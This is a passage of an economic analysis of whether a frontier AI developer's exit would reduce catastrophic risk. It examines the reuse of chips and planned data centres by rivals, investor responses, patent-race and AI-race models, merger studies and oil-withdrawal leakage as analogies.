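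Rental prices don't clearly show a glut of AI chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers the week to November 28, when the price of Nvidia's B200 rose to $9.52 an hour and the price of its B300 fell to $10.85. Prices for two older chips also rose.

The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 describes a small-scale example of a developer giving up chips in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, which summarizes a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, and SpaceX is looking for a new tenant from early 2027. SpaceX is asking about $5 an hour for each chip, roughly 23 percent below the going rate. It has also cut its rents for small groups of newer chips by 20 to 35 percent, but only to about what Anthropic and Google already paid for large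 groups. These cuts may mean that small customers no longer have to pay extra, rather than that demand has collapsed.

A 23 percent discount is much smaller than the 72 percent loss on aerospace machinery, although rents and sale prices aren't strictly comparable. SpaceX also expects the chips to change hands within months. At the asking rent, they would bring in about $550 million a quarter, roughly 6 percent of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing between July and September. If Anthropic left altogether, owners would have to find tenants for roughly eighteen times as much computing and would probably have to accept a bigger discount.

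Once a chip has been paid for, running it costs little more than the electricity and upkeep, so its owner gains by renting it out at almost any price above that. Other users would take up practically all the existing chips, perhaps 95 percent of them within a year. Some would be start-ups or companies running open-weight models, but frontier developers can generally pay the most, and several already own the buildings that house the chips.

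### When a better developer takes over

Computers can also be worth more to a rival than to the company that gave them up. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips at its Colossus 1 data center and with connecting it to its other sites. SpaceX could not make the facility work for Grok, xAI's model, and rented it to Anthropic, a developer that was ahead of it, for $1.25 billion a month.

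A developer's exit can speed up frontier research if its rivals use its chips more efficiently. If the developer gets only 60 percent as much research out of each chip as they do, and they acquire 80 percent of its chips when it leaves, they can do 133 percent as much research with those chips as it did with all of them (80 ÷ 60). The 60 and 80 percent are invented, but the effect is a real objection to the idea that closing a weak and careless developer must reduce risk. The same arithmetic favors an exit by a leader. If rivals get 10 percent less research out of Anthropic's chips than Anthropic does, acquiring 80 percent of them replaces only 72 percent of its research.

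SpaceX might not use the returned chips for Grok. Udinmwen reports that Elon Musk has sidelined some of the company's own AI projects and warned engineers that wasting GPUs could get them fired, because outside customers pay so much for the capacity. If renting remains more profitable, Anthropic's chips would go to the highest bidder, probably Google or OpenAI, and both would use them better than xAI did.

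### Data centers that don't exist yet

The existing chips are only part of what Anthropic has under contract. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is about 1.8 times what it would spend in a year at its July-to-September rate, but only 8 percent of the total. Many of the chips covered by the later payments do not exist yet.

If a large buyer disappears, rents fall. Lower rents encourage other users to take more chips, and they discourage builders from adding more. The share of the abandoned capacity that others take up is

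> *d* ÷ (*d* + *c*)

where *d* is the number of extra chips that other users take for each 1 percent fall in rents, and *c* is the number that builders cancel. For existing chips, *c* is zero, so other users take everything.

Suppose a developer gives up 400,000 future chips that it had planned to use, and each 1 percent fall in chip rents leads other users to take 10,000 more and builders to cancel 30,000. Rents then fall by 10 percent, other users take 100,000 chips, a quarter of the planned capacity, and builders cancel the other 300,000. If builders could not cancel any, rents would have to fall by 40 percent before other users took all 400,000.

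Whether builders would cancel depends on what limits AI's growth. If chip factories are running at full capacity, a cancelled order frees a place on the production line, and a rival gets its chips sooner. Likewise, if power is short, a rival can take over a site that has a power connection. In these conditions *c* is close to zero even for capacity that doesn't exist yet. If a lack of customers or financing limits growth instead, a cancelled data center may stay cancelled. The summer of 2026 looked more like the first situation, and November looked somewhat more like the second.

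Financing makes some projects harder to cancel than others. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt to Anthropic's plans for its own data centers. About $35 billion of it pays for TPU systems that will draw more than a gigawatt of power. Broadcom, which helps make TPUs, has promised to support much of this $35 billion under certain conditions if Anthropic stops paying. Capefearadvisors puts Broadcom's guarantee at $29 billion. A guarantor that will have to repay the lenders anyway has a strong reason to finish the project and find another tenant. Without such a guarantee, lenders would want to see the new tenant before they lend more.

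Under Microsoft's contract, by contrast, Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, so Microsoft bears the risk of building for a customer that leaves. Microsoft might finish building the capacity for its own use, but it would have less reason to hurry.

These differences matter enough that existing and planned capacity need separate estimates. The figures here cover only the computing that the departing developer used, or would have used, for frontier research:

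| | Existing chips | Planned capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share that somebody still uses or builds | 95% | 50% |
| Share of that going to rivals' frontier research | 67% | 67% |
| Recaptured | 63% | 33% |

All of these inputs are judgments, and the 67 percent is the least certain because no study has measured who takes over a frontier developer's chips. Considering only computing power, the exit of a developer with a relative hazard of 0.7 would stop lowering risk if rivals' researchers got more than 74 percent of the existing chips that stayed in use. That could easily happen if the chips went back to Google. The figure for planned capacity leaves much more room for error, unless chip factories turn out to be the bottleneck.

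An exit could therefore look worst soon after it happens, when rivals have the old chips, and better a few years later, when some planned data centers have not been built. Rivals' extra revenue from customers has the opposite effect because it pays for more building over time.

### Where investors would put their money

Investors who had planned to back the departing developer could back its rivals instead. The rivals would have one fewer competitor and many new customers, which would normally make them more attractive. But if a successful company shut down because it thought its product might kill everyone, investors might wonder whether its rivals would face new laws or lawsuits, or shut down too. Investors have never reacted to such an exit, but they have reacted to milder news.

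Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on November 30, after it announced a training delay of at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This shows that investors don't always punish a company for slowing down for safety, but not that they reward caution. Rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend and may have made the company look further ahead. The figure covers only the opening of one day's trading, and a proper test would subtract the movement of other technology shares that morning. A six-week delay also costs shareholders little when the company keeps selling its current models.

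Warnings have not deterred investors either. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, even though it had told buyers about the risk of human extinction. Most of them presumably thought the catastrophe unlikely, or saw no point in missing the profits if it was coming anyway. An exit would be a more convincing warning because the company would be giving up its own business, but investors who bought shares after reading about extinction in the prospectus might still be hard to convince.

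AI shares did fall steeply in November, for other reasons. Anthropic's shares dropped 8.5 percent on November 20, the day after they began trading, and Nvidia's dropped 14 percent. Nvidia's shares had by then lost 47.5 percent since October 6. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) lists a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, an investigation of the company's accounts, tighter credit, doubts about whether AI spending could last, and local votes against data centers. None of these was a developer's decision about safety, so the fall isn't evidence of how investors would respond to one. It does show that confidence in AI was already fragile. A developer leaving the race then would have done so while investors were, as one fund manager told Axios, "selling first and asking questions later".

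Lenders might react more strongly than shareholders, because an exit could leave them unpaid. Anthropic accounts for about 19 percent of the future business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract. If Anthropic defaulted, the companies that build data centers for AI developers would have to pay more to borrow, whatever anyone believed about safety. Google could keep building from its profits, but developers that depend on borrowed money, or on suppliers that do, would have to slow down.

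Even a modest slowdown of this kind would matter, because rivals' existing work is much larger than the departing developer's. Suppose rivals recapture 80 percent of the effort of a developer with a 30 percent share and a relative hazard of 0.7. Without the slowdown, its exit would raise risk. But a 10 percent cut in rivals' existing work would reduce leakage to 57 percent, and the exit would then lower risk. Money moving to rivals would raise leakage.

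The evidence from 2026 tends to suggest that money would move to rivals if a developer left in an orderly way and paid its bills. Investors kept buying through warnings, a government ban on Anthropic and a safety delay. A disorderly exit with large defaults would be more likely to slow the whole sector. It would also hurt many people who had nothing to do with frontier AI, which a developer leaving for ethical reasons would presumably want to avoid.

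Investors might also stay in the sector but avoid companies whose founders could decide to stop development, as Anthropic's founders can because of their special shares. If new investors insisted on more control, other developers would find it harder to leave the race later.

### Subletting, canceling and idling

A departing developer has some say over who gets its computers. It could keep its contracts and sublet the chips, end the contracts and hand the chips back, or keep paying and leave them switched off.

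Subletting brings in money and may let the developer choose its tenants. If its suppliers agreed, it could rent to hospitals, universities and climate scientists and forbid frontier training. But many of these tenants would otherwise have rented chips elsewhere. If a university moves 1,000 chips' worth of work to Anthropic's old machines, a rival could rent the 1,000 chips this frees at the university's former supplier. Subletting keeps chips from rivals only to the extent that tenants do work they couldn't otherwise have afforded, so a developer that wanted to limit how many chips reach rivals would have to charge very low rents.

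If Anthropic ends the contracts, the owners decide how the computers are used. Canceling capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered costs Anthropic little and may prevent some construction. Giving up Google's existing TPUs is probably the worst choice, because Google could end up with both the chips and the money. Anthropic would have to pay the difference between what it had spent and the minimum it had promised.

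Anthropic could keep the chips from other users by leaving them idle, provided the contract reserves particular machines for it. Spending less than the minimum would not be enough, because Google could rent out whatever Anthropic didn't use. Anthropic would have to occupy the capacity without using it to advance the frontier. Spending its budget on safety research, as Dickens proposes for a departing developer, would occupy the chips more usefully than leaving them idle. Anthropic could also continue serving customers with existing models, though that needs only about a quarter of the chips.

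Anthropic owes much of the money for its chips whether it uses them or not, so the added cost of leaving them idle is the rent it could have earned by subletting them. According to Sean, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale added $81 billion. With no revenue, that would cover roughly two years of its commitments, not counting wages and whatever shareholders claimed in court.

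Keeping the existing chips from rivals for two years could be enough. If the world's frontier computing power doubled every year, a developer's chips that make up 30 percent of it today would make up only 7.5 percent two years later, so rivals would gain much less from getting them then. To keep the planned data centers from rivals too, Anthropic would have to pay for them as they came online, and its money would run out before most of them existed.

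## Whether the remaining firms speed up or slow down

Even after taking on a departing developer's customers, staff and chips, a rival still does most of its frontier work with resources it already had. Even a small change in the pace of that work can therefore decide whether the exit lowers risk. Economists' models of research races differ on whether the remaining firms do more or less research when a competitor leaves.

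### Two patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined identical firms racing for a single prize, such as a patent. Each firm spends a sum *k* on research at the start. This buys a success rate, *h*(*k*), which is the firm's chance per year of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. Its rivals' success rates add up to *a*. If the prize is worth *W* on the day somebody wins it and the interest rate is *i*, the firm's expected profit is

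> *W* × *h*(*k*) ÷ (*a* + *h*(*k*) + *i*) − *k*

The firm keeps spending until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

> *W* × *h*′(*k*) × (*a* + *i*) ÷ (*a* + *h*(*k*) + *i*)² = 1

where *h*′(*k*) is the extra success rate that one more dollar buys. More rivals mean a larger *a*, so somebody else is more likely to win first and waste the firm's money. Each firm therefore invests less as rivals multiply, and more when one of them leaves.

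Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed how the firms pay. Apart from a fixed cost of entry, *F*, a firm in their race spends *k* per year until somebody wins, so its expected profit is

> (*W* × *h*(*k*) − *k*) ÷ (*a* + *h*(*k*) + *i*) − *F*

Extra rivals reduce a firm's chance of winning, but they also shorten the time for which it has to pay for research. A firm with no rivals can work slowly, because the prize will still be there next year. If it has several rivals, one of them could win the prize first, so it spends more per year than it would if one of them left.

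Suppose that three firms are racing, the interest rate is 10 percent, and a firm has to quadruple its spending to double its success rate. Suppose also that the prize in each model is just large enough to give every firm a success rate of one third per year, so somebody wins after 12 months on average. The table shows the result when one firm leaves.

| | Two firms that don't react | Two firms that pay up front | Two firms that pay as they go |
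| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in each firm's spending | 0 | +17% | −21% |
| Each firm's success rate per year | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Average time until somebody wins | 18 months | 16.7 months | 20.3 months |

In both models, the discovery comes later after a firm exits. Firms that pay up front spend more after the exit, but not enough to replace the firm that left. Loury proved this more generally, provided firms don't react too strongly to one another's spending, and Lee and Wilde also found that the discovery comes later.

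For the risk from total frontier effort, however, the difference between the models can determine whether the exit raises or lowers risk. Suppose a developer with 30 percent of the effort and a relative hazard of 0.7 leaves, and rivals recapture half its work. If they also increase their existing work by 17 percent, leakage reaches 90 percent and the exit raises risk. If they cut their existing work by 21 percent, leakage falls almost to zero and the exit lowers risk.

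Frontier developers pay both up front and as they go. Anthropic's minimum payments to its main cloud suppliers resemble the first, while its short-term computing deals resemble the second. Both models also assume that the remaining firms can freely reset their spending. Real developers couldn't do this quickly, because they would be tied to old contracts and might be unable to buy more chips. In the first year, a change of a few percent in either direction seems more likely than one of 17 or 21 percent.

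### Leaders and followers

Models that assume identical firms poorly describe a race in which one developer is ahead. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys models with leaders and followers. In one group of these models, each discovery makes the previous technology obsolete, and the current leader invests less than its challengers because its next success would partly replace profits it already earns. If the leader left such a race, the challenger that took its place would have less reason to hurry.

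In other models in the survey, experience gives a firm an advantage. Firms compete hardest when they are evenly matched, and one that falls far enough behind may give up. The leader can then reduce its effort, and Gilbert compares it to a yacht that holds its position by blocking its rivals' wind. A distant follower's exit would not affect such a leader. But Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a follower may work harder than the leader to catch up, while the leader relies on what it has already learned.

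*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind. A leader's exit would relieve the runner-up of the pressure of being behind, at least until a third firm caught up. The experiment is only suggestive about companies, because it tested individuals, who don't have boards, lawyers and safety staff.

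In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four colleagues argued that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. When firms are evenly matched, stronger competition gives each of them more reason to innovate, because getting ahead lets a firm escape that competition. But stronger competition also reduces what a laggard would earn by catching up, so laggards try less hard, and past some point this second effect is larger.

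An exit could therefore speed up or slow down the remaining firms, depending on where the industry was on the curve. The leading AI developers are only months apart, which suggests that their desire to escape competition is strong and that losing a competitor would weaken it. The effect could still be small, because OpenAI and Google would remain close rivals if Anthropic left, and neither could slow down much.

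Gilbert's survey also gives a reason to expect the remaining firms to speed up. Competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the winner gets an exclusive right to its discovery, but generally weakens it when others can use the discovery too, because the inventor has to share the profits with more firms. AI developers have trouble keeping discoveries to themselves, so each remaining firm might expect to earn more from research after an exit. The evidence Gilbert reviews gives little support to the idea that concentrated markets produce more new products, but some support to the idea that large firms gain more from improving their own production methods. AI research both creates products and improves production methods, since a better model is also a tool for further research.

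### Racing to the Precipice

Patent-race models treat the prize as harmless, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the possibility that the winner causes a disaster. In its model, each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If its safety level is 0.6, it has a 60 percent chance of succeeding and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

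Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing only its own level, under different assumptions about what the teams know.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the chance of disaster is

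> 1 − μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or zero when μ is at least *e* × *n*. More teams and greater enmity both raise the risk. A higher μ lowers it, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains less. If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, its safety level is *c* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can afford precautions in proportion to its lead, and its safety level is the lead divided by *e*.

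The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1. The last column extends the model to the case where the most capable of three teams leaves and the other two adjust.

| Enmity | What the teams know | Three teams | Two teams | Three teams, after the most capable leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | 67% | 50% | – |
| 1 | Own capability | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 75% | 67% | 75% |
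| 0.5 | Nothing | 33% | 0% | – |
| 0.5 | Own capability | 63% | 56% | 67% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 53% | 42% | 53% |

In all these cases, a race between two teams is safer than a race between three. That benefit disappears when the departing team is the most careful one. A team that knows its own capability takes more precautions the more capable it is, because it can do so and still win. The most careful team is therefore also the likely winner, and if it leaves, a less capable team is likely to win instead. With one fewer competitor, that team takes more precautions. At full enmity, the extra precautions exactly offset its lower capability. At half enmity, if teams know only their own capability, the extra precautions don't fully offset it, and the risk rises from 63 to 67 percent.

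A team might also be careful on principle. Suppose two ordinary teams choose a safety level of 0.5, as they would at full enmity with no information, and ignore a third team that insists on total safety. The third team finishes first only about 4 percent of the time, so its exit raises the risk only slightly, from 48 to 50 percent. Anthropic is one of the leaders, so the case of the capable, careful team fits it better.

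Removing a team can increase risk even when that team isn't the most careful. If μ is 3, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk rises from 7.4 percent with three teams to 8.3 percent with two. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is more likely to win when there are fewer teams.

The paper's most surprising result is that information about teams' capabilities can increase risk. A team has more reason to cut precautions if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. But in this model, the teams choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to one another later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change speed at any time. It finds that hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a long lead before its rival responds. AI developers observe one another for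 years, so the second model is probably the better guide to whether secrecy helps.

### When every firm shares the danger

Fewer firms can mean a slower race even if the industry's total resources stay the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely when one of them succeeds. In this model, if a developer left and its rivals took over all its resources, they would spend a larger share of the total on safety, and disaster would be less likely when one of them succeeded.

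How much the remaining firms slow down depends on an assumption about where the danger comes from. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must improve safety before a lab will accept it. With three labs, the delay must lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083, compared with a total of 1.39 when they race at full speed. With two labs, 0.050 is enough, because each lab bears more of the danger it creates and has only one competitor to win the prize from.

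The figure of 0.050 is based on the assumption that two labs at a given speed create as much total danger as three. If each lab instead creates a fixed amount of danger, Gan's formula gives about 0.075 for two labs, so they slow down much less. On the same assumption, the figure for four labs is about 0.080. If one of the four left, the other three would therefore demand slightly more from a delay and would speed up a little. So in this model, having fewer labs does not always make each one slower.

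An exit could also make rivals race harder if the departing developer was doing a large part of the safety research they used and nobody continued it. In Gan's model, if safety research produced a quarter less knowledge, waiting would achieve so little that all three labs would race as fast as they could. They would put 95 percent of their computing power into making models more capable, up from 50 percent, and the risk would rise from 75 to 89 percent. About 3 percentage points of that rise come from the extra speed, and the rest from the missing safety knowledge.

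Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's two models suggest that a firm's position in the race affects its willingness to wait. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms, any restraint comes from the leader, which holds back once it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle. The follower still races to catch up. If the leader left, the follower would move into the lead and take on the leader's reasons to wait.

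In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and a firm that sees its rival stop decides how much further to go alone. The firm stops at once if the danger already grows faster than the profits from advancing. Otherwise it continues until the danger does. A firm generally gains more from advancing when its rival is also advanced, so a firm that never had a rival would stop earliest. An exit could therefore lead the remaining firm to stop earlier than it otherwise would, even if it doesn't stop immediately. This assumes that executives see the danger accurately. In the model, they keep going if they think the danger is small.

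### What happened after mergers

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge. Most retrospectives of mergers between ordinary companies look at prices.

The economist John Kwoka surveyed many published studies of mergers and found that prices usually rose after the mergers he covered. Such a survey can mislead, though, because researchers tend to pick mergers that already looked worrying. His *U.S. antitrust and competition policy amid the new merger wave* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2017) examines how changes in competition policy had allowed ever-larger firms to emerge.

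Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, looked more systematically at American makers of packaged goods sold in supermarkets and similar shops. According to NBER's *Mergers in Consumer Packaged Goods and Consumer Prices*, they studied 50 mergers, each worth at least $280 million, affecting 126 product markets. In an earlier version, they reported that prices rose 1.5 percent on average and the quantity sold fell 2.3 percent. In the latest version, they put the average price change between −0.6 and 1.0 percent, depending on the method.

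Price changes varied widely around the average. In the earlier version, a quarter of the mergers cut prices by at least 5.1 percent, while another quarter raised them by at least 5.8 percent. The latest version gives a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points. Someone who knew only that two of these companies had merged could hardly predict whether prices would rise or fall. The data also probably exclude the most harmful mergers, since American regulators behave as if they challenge those they expect to raise prices by more than about 5 or 6 percent.

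Studies of research spending are closer to the question about AI. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) examined mergers between drug companies in Europe, comparing the firms involved with similar firms that the mergers did not affect. Patenting and research spending fell substantially at both the merged companies and their rivals. In an article quoted by Fierce Pharma, Haucap and Stiebale put the rivals' average fall at more than 20 percent within four years.

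If the remaining AI developers reacted that strongly, an exit would almost certainly reduce total effort. If a developer with a 30 percent share left and its rivals cut their existing work by 20 percent, that cut would equal 47 percent of the departing developer's work. Even if rivals recaptured all of its work, leakage would be only 53 percent.

The drug study probably exaggerates what would happen in AI. Companies often merge when their field is running out of promising ideas, which would lead rivals to cut research anyway, and comparing them with similar firms may not fully correct for this. Drugs also have strong patent protection, and Gilbert's survey suggests that losing a competitor weakens research incentives most where such protection exists. However, the study also shows that a patent-race model can explain its result if the firms were already doing a lot of research before the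 merger, and frontier AI developers already do a lot of research.

Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake studied hard-disk makers, whose number fell from about a dozen to three over two decades. They estimated that innovation rises with the number of competitors at first and then levels off. If AI is similar, losing a distant fourth or fifth developer would hardly affect the others' research, but going from three leaders to two could noticeably reduce it.

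A buyer may also end the work it has acquired. ITIF's *Comments to the FTC on Pharmaceutical Consolidation and Competition* (2021) summarizes an argument by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma about "killer acquisitions", in which an established company buys a young firm and discontinues its competing product. A rival that bought a cautious AI developer might cancel the developer's models. But the buyer can move the developer's researchers and chips to its own models, whereas a discontinued drug project leaves behind knowledge about one compound. The amount of frontier work would therefore fall by less than the number of competing models.

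Merger studies probably overstate how much a developer's exit would slow the remaining firms. After a merger, the combined company owns both sets of assets and gains nothing by competing with itself, so it may cut overlapping research. Its rivals face a larger competitor, which may discourage them. After an exit, several rivals can bid for the developer's assets and use them against one another, and none faces a larger competitor unless one buyer gets most of the assets. A fall in research also counts as a harm in merger studies, but it could improve safety here.

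### The release of ChatGPT

The best-known example of an AI developer speeding up because of a rival is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 at the time but released the chatbot with an older model. The New York Times reported in 2023 that OpenAI's executives wanted to release a chatbot quickly because they feared a competitor would do so first. The Atlantic reported later that year that OpenAI staff had heard Anthropic was working on one.

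Anthropic did not release Claude publicly until March 2023. If the reports are right, a rumor about a cautious developer's unreleased product was enough to make OpenAI hurry to release ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success then led Google to rush out its own chatbot. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have waited for GPT-4 before releasing a chatbot, and the competition to sell chatbots would have started later.

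This supports the view that a cautious developer makes its rivals faster, but OpenAI had already trained the model, so fear of Anthropic sped up only its release. Other companies were also working on chatbots and might have caused the same alarm a few months later.

An exit today would remove one cause of such alarms and leave several others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release to do more testing risks losing customers to less careful competitors. OpenAI would still face that risk with Google in the market. The exit might matter more for products where the departing developer was OpenAI's only close competitor. Coding tools could be an example, if customers thought the other tools were clearly worse.

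### What developers learn from one another

Developers also speed one another up by making discoveries that others can use. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a leader that accelerates often helps its competitors catch up. They write about the United States and China, but many of their examples concern individual companies.

A developer speeds up its rivals most directly by publishing its research. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Releasing a model that anyone can download has a similar effect. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and after R1 came out Meta reportedly assembled teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

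A developer can also help its rivals without sharing its methods. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to spend extra time reasoning before it answers. The company said little about how o1 worked, but the release showed that the approach succeeded on a large scale, so competitors could invest in it with much less fear of failure. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

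A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. This depends on somebody else building the better model first. Arbel and Tokson report that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. They also cite Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

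The more the followers depend on a leader, the more its exit slows them. Suppose a leader makes 12 months' worth of progress each year. The runner-up makes 8 months' worth through its own research and copies enough from the leader to stay 4 months behind. When the leader stops, the runner-up takes about five months to reach the old frontier. After that it has nobody to copy and advances at two thirds of the leader's speed. A runner-up that had matched the leader's pace without copying would reach the frontier in four months and continue at the leader's speed. In this invented example, the exit delays progress at the frontier by a few months in both cases, but it has a lasting effect on speed only if the runner-up relied on the leader's ideas.

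No AI company fits the role of leader, because the top developers keep overtaking one another and each learns from the others. Suppose each company owes a third of its progress to learning from two rivals, split equally between them. If one rival left, each remaining company would progress about a sixth more slowly, even if it spent just as much on research. It might make up part of this loss by learning more from the remaining rival, which would sometimes have made the same discoveries as the one that left.

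Some knowledge spreads much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson point out that the leaders in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have stayed ahead for decades because their rivals lack the factories and practical experience. If AI progress depended mainly on chips and money, a developer's exit would take few ideas from its rivals and leave them more chips. DeepSeek's quick follow-up to o1 with R1 suggests that ideas matter a lot, but this is one example, and DeepSeek may already have been working on reasoning.

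A leader's exit would also affect companies that prefer to let others take the first risks. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay releasing a new kind of AI so that it can learn from a rival's experience. If the rival leaves, the firm has to wait longer or experiment for itself. A cautious developer may be the best one to go first with a dangerous capability, because its testing could reveal problems that its successor might discover through an accident.

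Leaks also reduce the reward for being ahead. In Gan's model, if every lab had to publish its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow down as much as if they had agreed on a common speed, because no lab could gain a lead. Real discoveries leak only partly and after a delay, so labs still gain by racing. If the departing developer had published more than its rivals, the remaining firms would be more secretive on average, and a firm that found something new could expect to stay ahead for longer. Each firm would then have more reason to hurry, although it would also have fewer ideas to borrow.

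How an exit affects what rivals learn from the developer depends on what it does with its existing work. If its staff move to rivals, they bring unpublished methods, which gives those rivals a one-time speedup. If it keeps selling its old models, rivals can go on distilling them, but they gain less each month as their own models improve. Only new discoveries would keep helping rivals, and the developer stops making those when it ends its frontier research. Continuing the research but withholding the model is less effective at keeping rivals from learning, because an announcement can be enough to show them what is possible. Competitors learned from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview that a model could find software flaws as well as it did, even though they could not freely copy its answers.

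## What happened when firms withdrew from harmful work elsewhere

Companies and governments have sometimes given up profitable work because they thought it did harm. Critics usually replied that somebody else would do it instead. That was true of software for analyzing drone footage and roughly half true of oil. For several years it was much less true of the drugs that American states use in executions.

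### Oil left in the ground

When a country stops pumping some of its oil, the world price rises. Other producers respond by pumping more and consumers respond by using less, so leakage depends on which group reacts more strongly. Economists measure these reactions with elasticities. A supply elasticity of 0.6 means that a 1 percent rise in price increases output by 0.6 percent. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the leakage rate as

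> supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity − demand elasticity)

The demand elasticity is negative because people buy less at higher prices.

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day, one country withdraws 1 million, the supply elasticity is 0.6 and the demand elasticity is −0.4. A 1 percent rise in price then brings 0.6 million extra barrels from other producers and cuts consumption by 0.4 million, which together offset the 1 million withdrawn. Leakage, the share of withdrawn oil that other producers replace, is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4), or 60 percent, and the world burns 400,000 fewer barrels a day.

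Leakage would reach 100 percent only if consumers ignored price completely, or if other producers would supply any amount at the current price. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible. They ran 1.53 million simulations using a range of elasticities and emissions data, and world emissions fell in nearly 99 percent of them. Withdrawing a barrel of oil typically avoided 40 to 50 percent of the emissions that barrel would have caused.

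As in the effort calculation for AI, withdrawal helps if leakage is lower than the relative hazard, which for oil is the emissions per barrel of the withdrawn oil divided by the emissions per barrel of the oil that replaces it. Oil from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions per barrel. Withdrawing a barrel saves about 280 kilograms if the replacement oil also comes from oil sands, and about 350 if it is a typical mix of the world's oil. A cautious AI developer is more like a producer of unusually clean oil, and the simulations show a small chance that withdrawing clean oil would raise emissions if much dirtier oil replaced it.

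Norway extracts its oil relatively cleanly and pumps about 2 percent of the world's supply. *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) estimated what would happen if it pumped less. The paper assumed that a 1 percent rise in the oil price would cut demand by 0.5 percent and raise supply by 0.5 percent from producers outside OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. For each tonne of carbon dioxide in the oil that Norway left underground, world emissions would fall by 0.35 to 0.38 tonnes, depending on how OPEC behaved. Other oil producers would offset a little over half of the cut, and consumers switching to coal and gas would offset another 9 or 10 percent.

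Norway's clean extraction made little difference to this result. On the study's assumptions, extracting a tonne of oil causes less than a third as much emissions in Norway as elsewhere outside OPEC. But burning the oil causes at least ten times as much as extracting it in either place, so Norway's relative hazard is about 0.94. Precautions could matter much more in AI if most of the danger depends on how a developer trains, tests and guards its models.

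Despite the high leakage, Fæhn and colleagues concluded that Norway should make about two thirds of its contribution to global emissions cuts by pumping less oil. Some of its aging fields earned so little that closing them would have cost almost nothing, and cutting only consumption would have more than doubled the cost. This argument applies less to a frontier developer, which would have to give up its most valuable work.

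Other producers also need time to replace the lost oil. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) used 84 changes in oil taxes between 2000 and 2019 to estimate how companies respond. It found that higher taxes mainly reduced exploration, with no sign that companies moved their activity to other countries. It then simulated an extra 20-percentage-point tax on production in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the simulation, producers elsewhere offset 16 to 37 percent of the cut in the first five years, but 58 to 82 percent by the end of the century, because the higher oil price led them to find and develop new fields. Replacement can be even slower at first. *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil Supply* (Kilian and Patel, 2026) used evidence from this year's war and found that American producers barely respond to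 a price rise within three months.

All these estimates assume that the withdrawn oil stays in the ground. If an AI developer closed, rivals could use its computers and hire its staff almost at once, so they would probably replace its work faster than the oil figures suggest.

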